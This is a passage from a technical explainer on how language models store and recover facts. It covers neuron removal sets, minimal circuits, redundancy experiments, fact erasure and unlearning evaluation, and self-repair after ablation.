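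An average threshold can be misleading even when carriers are removed at random. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (Marichal, 2014) describes a fuller summary called the signature. For components that fail in random order, it lists the probability that the system fails at the first loss, at the second, and so on. With the 12 unequal carriers, recall fails at the sixth loss on average, if a tie counts as a failure, but it fails at exactly the sixth in only 14% of random orders, compared with 23% for the fourth and 35% for the eighth.

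### Two separate groups can mean opposite things

Marichal uses the reliability theory terms "path sets" for sufficient sets and "cut sets" for removal sets. As long as losing a component never helps the system, each kind of set determines the other. A group is a removal set exactly when it contains at least one member of every sufficient set. In one of Marichal's examples, a system of four components works if 1 and 2 survive, or 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. The smallest removal sets are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, since each contains at least one member of all three sufficient sets.

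Suppose an experimenter finds two groups of neurons with no member in common. If each group is sufficient, recall is redundant. The model can lose either group and still answer, and erasing the answer requires removing at least one neuron from each. If each group is a removal set, losing either one erases the answer, so the survivors must include at least one neuron from each. Finding two separate groups that each change the answer when removed therefore shows that recall can be disrupted in two places, which is different from the model storing the fact twice.

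A small change elsewhere in the network can determine whether one half of the carriers is enough for recall or the model needs carriers from both halves. In the 6-out-of-12 system, each half is enough, however the carriers are split. If the rest of the network subtracted 6.5 instead of 5, the model would need seven carriers, and losing either half would prevent recall.

If no carrier has a negative weight, an additive model can't have two separate sufficient sets and also two separate removal sets. Two separate sufficient sets each need a total weight above $t$, so all the carriers together must have more than $2t$. Two separate removal sets must each leave less than $t$ behind, which is possible only if the total is below $2t$. The earlier example, in which A1 and A2 together or B1 and B2 together produce "Paris", has both. Its sufficient sets are the two pairs, and its removal sets include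 A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Finding both kinds of separate sets for one fact is therefore evidence that the carriers interact.

The same relationship gives the worst-case threshold. If the smallest removal set among $n$ carriers has $r$ members, then any $n - r + 1$ survivors preserve the answer, because only $r - 1$ carriers are missing, which is too few to break it. In the unequal example, the smallest removal set is the three large carriers, so any ten survivors are enough.

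Language models can violate the assumption that further losses never help. In GPT-2 small, for example, replacing the activations of all 144 attention heads did less damage than replacing those of 26. Ablating a removal set may then prevent recall even though a sufficient set is intact, because the other surviving neurons push the model towards a wrong answer.

### Why searches can overestimate the smallest set

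Most searches for a small sufficient set start with all components in place and remove them one at a time, keeping any whose loss would change the answer. If such a search tests the large carriers first in the unequal example, it removes two of them and one small one, then stops. The nine survivors have a margin of 0.5, and removing any one of them would change the answer, even though three well-chosen carriers would have been enough.

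Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give these outcomes different names. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any one component makes it fail, and cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit works. They prove that removing components one at a time, until no single removal leaves a working circuit, produces a locally minimal circuit, and that the computation needed grows with the square of the number of components. This guarantee is weak. Their toy logic network has a working circuit of three components that fails if any one is removed but works if a particular two are removed together, because those two cancel each other.

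Hadad and colleagues also use the relationship between circuits and the groups that block them to find smaller circuits. They tested their methods on image models, where they could prove that a circuit works for a range of slightly altered inputs. For language models, the reported size of a "minimal" circuit is usually only an upper limit on the size of the smallest possible circuit.

### The Lion King experiment

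*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a removal experiment from Nick Cammarata's essay on the interpretability of neurons, discussed earlier. Qwen3-32B was given a riddle about the Pride Lands, where *The Lion King* is set, and answered "Scar", the film's villain. With a group of 18 neurons removed, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers instead, that probability was 0.91.

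The 18 neurons are a removal set, but the experiment doesn't show whether removing 17, or four, or a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz notes that the essay also doesn't report how its author chose the size of the group or what intervention removed the neurons. Qwen3-32B was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so the follow-up used three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and its own groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

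The prompts were two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model has to work out that the main character is Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and recall who killed his father. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions. The models answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions, and their typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer. For each model, Yavuz kept the questions where it got both steps and the full question right with a margin of at least 1, which left 11 for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

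For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, six for their large measured effects and six for their large estimated effects. Yavuz patched them at the last token of the prompt, replacing their activations on the combined question with their activations on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the first token of the right answer minus that of the bridge. Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 10 of 11 chains in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped the answer.

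Far fewer neurons than the full group were often enough to flip the answer. The table gives the smallest subset that did so, first for the Lion King chain and then across all the chains that the full group flipped. The third column applies the formula $n - r + 1$.

| Model | Lion King: smallest flipping subset | Lion King: untouched neurons that always preserve "Scar" | All flipped chains: median smallest subset (range) | Chains with separate flipping subsets |
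|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 9 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 5 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 6 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

In Qwen, patching any three of the 12 neurons doesn't flip "Scar" to "Simba", so any nine untouched neurons are enough to preserve the answer. Eight aren't always enough, because patching some sets of four changes the answer. For the same question, the worst-case threshold is five untouched neurons in Llama and six in Gemma, although the three models are similar in size.

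Eight of the 28 chains that the full group flipped were more fragile. Patching a single neuron was enough to flip them, so their worst-case threshold was all 12. In the other four chains, the answer survived with all 12 neurons patched, and no smaller subset flipped it either.

These thresholds don't measure how many neurons the models need to recall the answer, because the rest of the network stayed intact, as did the 12 neurons' activations at earlier positions in the prompt. Patching also adds support for the wrong answer, the bridge. Across the three models, patching the full group lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1, so this added support accounted for about half of the change in margin. The remaining neurons had to offset it as well as make up for the missing contributions. With ablation alone, more neurons might have to be ablated before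 the answer changed.

Yavuz also zeroed a separately selected group of 12 neurons for each chain. This lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 5.4 and raised the bridge's by only 2.7. Qwen still switched from "Scar" to "Simba", so the Lion King result doesn't depend on patching. But when Qwen was asked where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, zeroing made it answer "France" rather than Italy (the right answer) or Leonardo (the bridge). The margin over the bridge would not fully capture such an error. The subset sizes in the table are all for the patched groups. Yavuz reports results for subsets of zeroed neurons in a separate experiment on capitals, but those neurons seemed to carry nothing specific to the question.

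### Separate flipping subsets and confident answers

The last column of the table counts the chains in which removing either of two subsets with no neuron in common flipped the answer. By the reasoning above, these subsets are separate removal sets, so they are not evidence of spare copies of the fact.

Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a clean margin below 4, but in only four of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz presents this as exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results, and the chains with high margins may differ in other ways. Still, the link is expected if the effects simply add. Two separate subsets can each overcome the margin only if their combined effect is more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small.

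In the other nine high-margin chains, any two subsets whose patching flipped the answer shared at least one neuron. So if patching four neurons flips the answer, patching the other eight can't, because the two sets share no neuron. The answer therefore survives when only those four are left untouched, but not when only the other eight are.

### Do the twelve neurons back each other up?

In the Lion King chain, the effect grew gradually as more neurons were ablated, with no sudden step, and the choice of neurons made a clear difference at each subset size. Across all the chains, the sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effects of the subsets well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.90 in Qwen, 0.89 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. The flips in this experiment therefore seem to happen mostly because the margin shrinks gradually until it crosses zero.

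The fitted slopes were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, so subsets typically had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their members' individual effects. Neurons that back each other up would have a combined effect larger than the sum, so the slopes show no evidence of backup within these groups. But Yavuz chose the neurons for their individual effects, and such a search tends to miss neurons in OR gates.

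Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold for noise. This is compatible with slopes below one, because a group of 12 neurons has 66 pairs and small interactions can add up. If ablating each neuron alone lowers the margin by 0.8, the single effects total 9.6. If ablating any pair lowers the margin by 0.03 less than the sum of its two single effects, ablating the whole group lowers it by 7.6, or 21% less than the total. Yavuz's measurements could not have detected an interaction of 0.03, because their rounding error was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits.

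Yavuz's results also contain indirect evidence that the neurons' contributions don't simply add. Seven chains were in the test set for all three models. In Gemma, the median effect of the full group on these chains was 1.80 times the clean margin, yet five of the seven had separate flipping subsets. At least two of those five must therefore have had a full-group effect below twice the margin, which is too small for two separate flips if the contributions add. Either the effects level off as more neurons change, as the slopes suggest, or some of the 12 neurons have the opposite effect.

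### Redundant voting

The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour vowel-initial words after "an" tolerate losses much better. They form one of thousands of "neuron communities" that Shilov and colleagues found without deciding in advance what to look for. For ten million prompts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores, linked neurons that appeared together far more often than expected, and split the resulting network into groups of at most 128. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it clearly changed the model's prediction, but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers instead preserved it. On 10.3% of the prompts, at least one group passed in at least one layer.

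Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts to see how many the model needs. They measured the change in the prediction with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Before the test, they removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except four "always on" neurons that matter on many kinds of prompts.

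The table compares some of their results with a rough additive model. In this model, the rest of the network gives vowel-initial words a margin of −4.6 over all other words, the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 add 4.7, 4.0 and 2.1, and the other three add 2.5 in total. If the intact language model gives almost all the probability to vowel-initial words, and the ablations don't change the relative probabilities of those words, the KL divergence at margin $m$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$.

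| Surviving neurons | Reported KL divergence | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.02 |
| Layers 14 and 5 only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 | 0.20 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.61 |

Removing any one of the six neurons leaves the KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six. This is true even of the neuron in layer 14, which produces most of the group's effect by itself. Removing the layer 5 neuron along with it raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing the layer 12 neuron too raises it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues count a group as sufficient on a prompt if the divergence is at most 0.2. Applied to these averages, this cutoff gives a best-case threshold of two neurons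 and a worst-case threshold of five, because any five are enough but some groups of four are not.

Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement redundant voting, because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. The additive model fits the results closely, so the votes could add up, but the fit proves little because the model has five adjustable numbers and only eight results to match. It also gets at least one comparison wrong. It predicts that the neurons in layers 14 and 12 would preserve the language model's prediction better than those in layers 5 and 12, but they did no better when measured.

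Removing more neurons also did less harm in the case of the "an" neurons. On a wider sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing just these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing them along with almost every other MLP neuron in the same six layers gave 3.15. Some of the other neurons in those layers apparently made the prediction worse once the six were gone.

Another community has no such tolerance. Its seven neurons help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. For example, after a passage about malware disguised as a file called "Delta.exe", the intact model predicts "Delta" where the file's name should recur, but with the seven neurons removed it predicts "location". In the subset test, removing one particular neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This neuron alone is a removal set, so the worst-case threshold is all seven,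 however many of the others the model could do without.

Neither of these behaviours is factual recall. Choosing a word that fits after "an" is grammar, and "Delta" was already in the prompt. When Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the communities by function, only 3.7% fell under retrieval and computation, a category that includes arithmetic and copying as well as factual recall. Yavuz's chains are closer to factual recall because the models must supply "Scar" from memory, but they must also combine two facts.

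### What it takes to erase a fact

People may want to erase a fact from a model for reasons such as privacy or copyright. To do this by removing neurons, they need to remove at least one neuron from every sufficient set for every wording of the question. Suppose the model can answer one wording if neurons 1 and 2 survive, or if 3 and 4 do, and can answer another if 3 and 4 survive, or if 5 and 6 do. Removing neurons 1 and 3 makes the model fail on the first wording, but it can still answer the second using 5 and 6. Erasing the fact on both wordings takes at least three removals, one from each pair. Each further wording can add sufficient sets, so someone who tests only one wording is likely to remove too few neurons.

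A flip is also a weak standard for forgetting. In the Lion King experiment on Qwen3-32B, "Scar" still had a probability of 0.24 after the removal, so a user who sampled several answers would probably see it. Removing a fact completely requires pushing the margin well below zero.

The neurons that matter for one wording may also matter for others. When Yavuz applied the same 12-neuron groups to rephrased questions, the subsets with the largest effects were almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But in the *Knowledge Localization* experiments described earlier, erasing the neurons found for one wording often barely affected recall with other wordings. Yavuz's measure compares only the order of the effects and covers only rephrasings that the model answered with a margin of at least 1, so a removal set for one wording may not work for another.

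Most unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget something, retrain the weights instead of removing chosen neurons, but they face the same problem. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for complete deletion. In its example, the model must forget that Avery Collins works at Northbridge University. The deletion succeeds only if the model no longer reveals this when someone rephrases the question, leaves a blank to fill in, asks about related facts, requests a list or reverses the relation.

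Suppressing the direct answer can leave much of this knowledge accessible. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that unlearning made a Qwen model's direct recall collapse, with perplexity as high as 2,531, but the model still answered 58% to 69% of the benchmark's indirect questions correctly. One model that was supposed to have forgotten Elon Musk named him in its reasoning to connect the Hyperloop with Neuralink. A Llama model seemed to forget more thoroughly, but mainly because unlearning had damaged the model overall.

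A model may also be able to infer a fact that it no longer recalls directly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. Even if a model forgets that they are siblings, it may remember that Arthur Weasley is the father of both and Molly the mother of both. Either parent is enough to infer the relationship, so erasing it requires removing the direct fact, plus one of the two facts about Arthur and one of the two about Molly. Wang and colleagues search for such chains of facts and then compute the set with the lowest total weight that breaks them all, giving more weight to facts that the model is more confident about. This applies the rule for removal sets to facts instead of neurons. They acknowledge that the method works only for the chains that the search finds.

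Later changes can partly undo a successful erasure. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, raised the negative log-probability of the right completion from 0.05 to 8.91. When the experimenters then erased two unrelated facts, that value fell to 5.21 and then to 4.85. If the completion were a single token, its probability would have dropped from about 95% to 0.01%, then recovered to 0.8%. A single check right after the first erasure would have missed this partial recovery.

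Erasing a fact thoroughly can also weaken other facts, because facts share carriers. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), a typical unlearning step against "The capital of France is Paris" weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. This figure comes from the similarity between the weight changes that would erase each fact, not from a test of the model's answers. Most of what the model represents while completing the France sentence is general, so removing enough neurons to block every route to "Paris" may also remove many that the model needs for "Madrid".

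## Do other parts of the network take over when carriers are removed?

A model can keep its answer after losing a carrier for two reasons. The surviving carriers may still contribute exactly what they did before, because the intact model had more support than it needed, as with the redundant "an" neurons. Or later components may change their output in response to the loss, which is called self-repair. The answer is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to check whether the remaining components behave differently after the ablation.

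### Direct effect, total effect and the gap

The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the margin when only that component's contribution disappears and all later components keep the outputs they had in the intact network. The total effect is the change when the later components recompute their outputs, as in an ordinary ablation. The difference between the two is the compensation.

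In a made-up example, head A adds 2 to the margin of "Paris". A later neuron, S, subtracts half of what A adds. A later head, B, contributes nothing while A is active but adds 0.6 when A is removed. The rest of the network adds 3.

| Component | Intact model | A removed, others frozen | A removed, others free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron S | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
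| Rest of the network | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Margin | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |

The direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −0.4, a gap of 1.6. Only 0.6 of this comes from a component that took over A's work. The other 1.0 comes from S, which had been lowering the margin and stopped when A's signal disappeared.

If three neurons each add 1 to the margin and don't affect one another, removing one has a direct and a total effect of −1, so there is no gap, even if the model still gives the same answer. The gap can also be negative. In an earlier example, a neuron added only 0.2 to the margin directly but activated three others, and removing it lowered the margin by 4.7.

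### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of this gap in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer or MLP block at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's leading answer.

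For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also break later components that depend on the missing one. In their examples, after they ablated an attention layer, attention layer 20 contributed more to the leading answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

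The late MLP blocks also responded. In the intact model, many of them lowered the leading token's logit, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted this token was ablated. In the toy example, the later attention layer behaves like B and the MLP blocks like S. Attention accounted for much more of the response to early ablations, but when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

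At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly added 2 to the logit would lower it by about 0.6. At layer 23, a linear fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. The slope of such fits was below one at every layer past the 13th, which means that the compensation was incomplete on average.

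One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and might make it better at working without them. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair after training without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may occasionally break components and therefore favor robustness.

These experiments ablated single layers, each containing many heads or thousands of neurons. They show that the network compensates for some losses during factual recall, but not how much it can still compensate after several losses.

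### Repair by rescaling and by less erasure

Compensation is much less regular when researchers remove single heads and test the model on ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) did with several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect of removing it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

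Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair in every model family, but the amount for a given head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and they described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

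The first is the final normalisation (LayerNorm in many models), which enlarges what remains when an ablation shortens the residual stream. It divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length, $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it. For a margin $M$ and a direct effect $\Delta$, when nothing else changes, the new margin is

$$M' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(M + \Delta)$$

Suppose the margin is 10, the direct effect is −0.5, and the normalisation factor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The new margin is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$ instead of 9.5. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss because it enlarges the whole remaining margin.

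Rushing and Nanda estimated that, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation made up for an average of about 30% of the head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication. The shares for individual tokens were so extreme that they capped them at 0% and 100%, and the average could partly reflect tokens where normalisation made up for more than the whole loss.

Rescaling at this last step can't change the sign of a margin, so it can make losses look smaller but can't move the recall threshold by itself.

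The second mechanism, anti-erasure, works like neuron S in the table. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads its output adds $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the early component also removes the later neuron's contribution, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. After Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP block made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

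The neurons that compensated varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out. Neurons that compensate on one factual prompt therefore may not compensate on the next.

### Backup heads

The backup heads of GPT-2 small are the best-known candidates for components that really take over. In the task with Mary and John, three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for much of the loss. Removing these eight along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

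Removing a dormant backup alone from the intact model has no visible effect, as with a member of an OR gate. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers in place, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

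They then removed the name movers while fixing the outputs of the heads they had found at their values from the intact model. The margin fell sharply, so the changes in these heads had been supporting the answer. But the test would give the same result for a head that lowered the margin in the intact model and stopped doing so after the removal. It also compares only two conditions, with and without the name movers, so it can't show whether a backup switches on at some level of damage or responds gradually from the start.

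### Every ablation as a dose

An experimenter can see the response between those two conditions by changing a component gradually. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* and concluded that compensation is mostly the release of an opposition that was already there. On this account, certain later components always push against a carrier's signal and stop when an ablation removes it, so the model has no separate response to damage.

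They tested this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt asked whether a factual statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept the pairs that the model judged correctly. They calculated the margin by comparing the logits of words such as "True" and "False".

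In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for just over half of the verdict. This was the drop in the margin when they gave the core neurons their activations from the partner statement. They then varied the strength of this change. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

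A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, and doses below −1 push it further in the wrong direction.

Ordinary ablations can also be measured on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to its average over both kinds of statement, 2, is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes the verdict further towards "False" than the false statement's own activation would. The dose varies from pair to pair, so two experiments described as removing a neuron may have changed its activation by very different amounts.

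At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They did this by swapping in its activation from the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed to match, and recording how far the margin fell. A component that switches on when the core fails should contribute a constant amount at first and then jump. A component that responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

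$$E(\lambda) = e_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $e_0$ is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal about truth, and $\gamma$ is its sensitivity to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's falls. One with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is evidence against an abrupt switch, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit equally well. They chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion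 of counterweights may differ in the rest of the network.

The fitted lines for the paper's main example in each model show what happens to a counterweight when the signal disappears. Values are contributions to the margin, in logits.

| Model | Intact (dose 1) | Signal gone (dose 0) | Signal reversed (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
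| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

None of the four neurons supports the correct verdict when the core only loses its signal, so "taking over" is a poor description of what they do in that case. They still lower the margin, but by less. Those in Llama and Gemma do support the correct verdict once the core pushes towards the wrong answer, and the one in Qwen does so only when that push is even stronger.

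The weights partly predict a later component's sensitivity. It tended to be larger when a core neuron's output vector aligned more closely with the weights through which the component reads the stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts the component's effect in the intact model about equally well.

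### Removing two carriers at once

Three of the models had two core neurons, so Ahmad and colleagues could compare changing one with changing both. The counterweights responded more strongly to the joint change at every dose. In Mistral, their response to the two smallest joint changes was larger than the sum of the responses to each neuron alone. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the unchanged neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only the other changes.

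This doesn't seem to be a general rule. In Gemma, when the core took the partner's values, the average response was 0.34 for one neuron alone, 0.13 for the other, and 0.43 for both together, slightly less than the sum of 0.47. The gap grew at larger doses. Compensation for a second lost carrier may be larger or smaller than for the first, and the effects of single removals don't show which.

### How far the accounts conflict

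The dose account is consistent with much of the earlier work. An anti-erasure neuron that adds $-0.7x$ is a counterweight, and so is a late MLP block that lowers the leading token's logit in proportion to the support for that token. The nearly linear compensation that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 also fits the account.

Backup heads are harder to reconcile with the dose account. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-2 small's two-names task and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the reported backup is a release of opposition. But a head can have a negative slope without opposing anything in the intact model. If $e_0 = 0.8$ and $\gamma = -0.8$, the head contributes nothing at dose 1 and 0.8 at dose 0. Gong and colleagues would call this head a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would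 call it a counterweight. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such a head responds gradually, and the dose account does not yet explain the other three heads.

Rushing and Nanda offer another reason to doubt that backups are a separate kind of component. On more general text, some of GPT-2 small's backup heads also moved names without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. This would also be a standing response, but one in which later heads do take over.

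Ahmad and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their claim that self-repair has one explanation. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the measured response for three example neurons, but they measured this by swapping activations. Swapping an activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting it does, and they accept that normalisation matters for deletions. The 4.5% therefore doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, and explaining self-repair after deletions still requires at least two mechanisms.

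The counterweights may also be too weak to account for the Hydra effect. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral chat models, the main examples restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention destroyed, and 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. The comparison with McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% is loose, because theirs covers every later component and a different kind of intervention, but most of that repair remains unexplained.

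### What compensation does to the removal curve

Each account predicts a different curve as an experimenter removes more carriers. In the additive margin model with 12 equal carriers, the margin starts at 6, falls by 1 with each removal and reaches zero at the sixth. The table adds three kinds of compensation. In the first, later components restore 40% of every loss. In the second, they fully offset every loss until they have supplied 4 logits. In the third, a backup that adds 4 logits switches on at the sixth removal.

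| Carriers removed | No compensation | Proportional | Full until used up | Late switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | −2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three forms of compensation move the threshold from the sixth removal to the tenth, so we couldn't distinguish them by recording only whether each answer is right or wrong. We could distinguish them by measuring the margin. It declines more gently throughout if compensation is proportional, stays flat and then falls more steeply if compensation runs out, and recovers partway through if compensation switches on late.

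Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closest to measuring such a curve. They removed more and more of the attention heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and split the compensation into its sources. With ten heads removed, the compensation was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression by later heads, 0.51 from changes in all the other components, and 0.14 from normalisation.

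In the intact model, the heads that suppress the answer lowered the margin by only 0.41 logits. They had already restored 0.32 logits by suppressing less, so they could add little more. The other components continued to compensate, and once twenty or more heads were removed, they contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. With the most heads removed, the average margin was still positive but would have been negative without this compensation, which therefore delayed the flip, at least for the average prompt.

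Compensation may delay the loss of recall less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, more than made up for the loss, and its margin rose by 0.05 logits. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. Its later heads had suppressed the answer by only 0.2 logits before the removal, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model, so there was less suppression to release.

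These curves concern names that appear in the prompt. For facts, McGrath and colleagues found roughly proportional compensation across prompts, but they removed only one layer at a time. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an intervention on facts by pushing the core neurons progressively further in the wrong direction. The three models they checked in detail, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, still gave the right verdict when the core had its partner's value but gave the wrong one at the next dose, −3.

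On true statements, four equal steps in dose lowered Llama's margin by 2.07, 2.27, 2.48 and 2.70 logits. The same steps lowered Gemma's by 2.85, 2.38, 1.09 and 0.54, and Qwen's followed a similar pattern. None of the three margins stayed flat before falling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the shrinking drops in Gemma and Qwen to compensation that grows with the dose. However, Gemma's main source of compensation changed mostly in the first step, rising from −1.42 to 0.47, and then only to 1.06, 1.18 and 1.22, so it can't explain why the later drops were so small.

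Experiments that amplify one or two neurons, or that test how a model judges statements, don't directly show how recall of a missing word changes as carriers are removed one after another. The closest result to a flat stretch in factual recall comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues, who removed sets of neurons and found that the completion probability stayed fairly high until the last set was removed. They didn't measure whether other components changed their output, so the pattern could reflect compensation running out or just the effect of softmax. An experimenter could distinguish the two by removing one fact's carriers step by step, once with the later components free to respond and once with them frozen at their outputs from the intact model, and comparing the margins.

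## Does a sudden collapse show that the fact was lost?

When researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one particular neuron zeroed and 0.46 with two. With three zeroed, the probability fell to 0.000005, and about 30,700 other tokens ranked higher. This drop does not by itself show a threshold for recalling the fact, because with the same three neurons zeroed, the model also answered "What is 2 + 2?" and three other simple questions with strings of slashes.

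An ablation can produce a wrong answer without removing the fact. It may damage the model as a whole, remove a constant signal that every answer depends on, or give later layers activations unlike those in normal use. These causes often occur together, because removing a constant signal can produce unusual activations, and both can damage the whole model.

### A few neurons that the whole model needs

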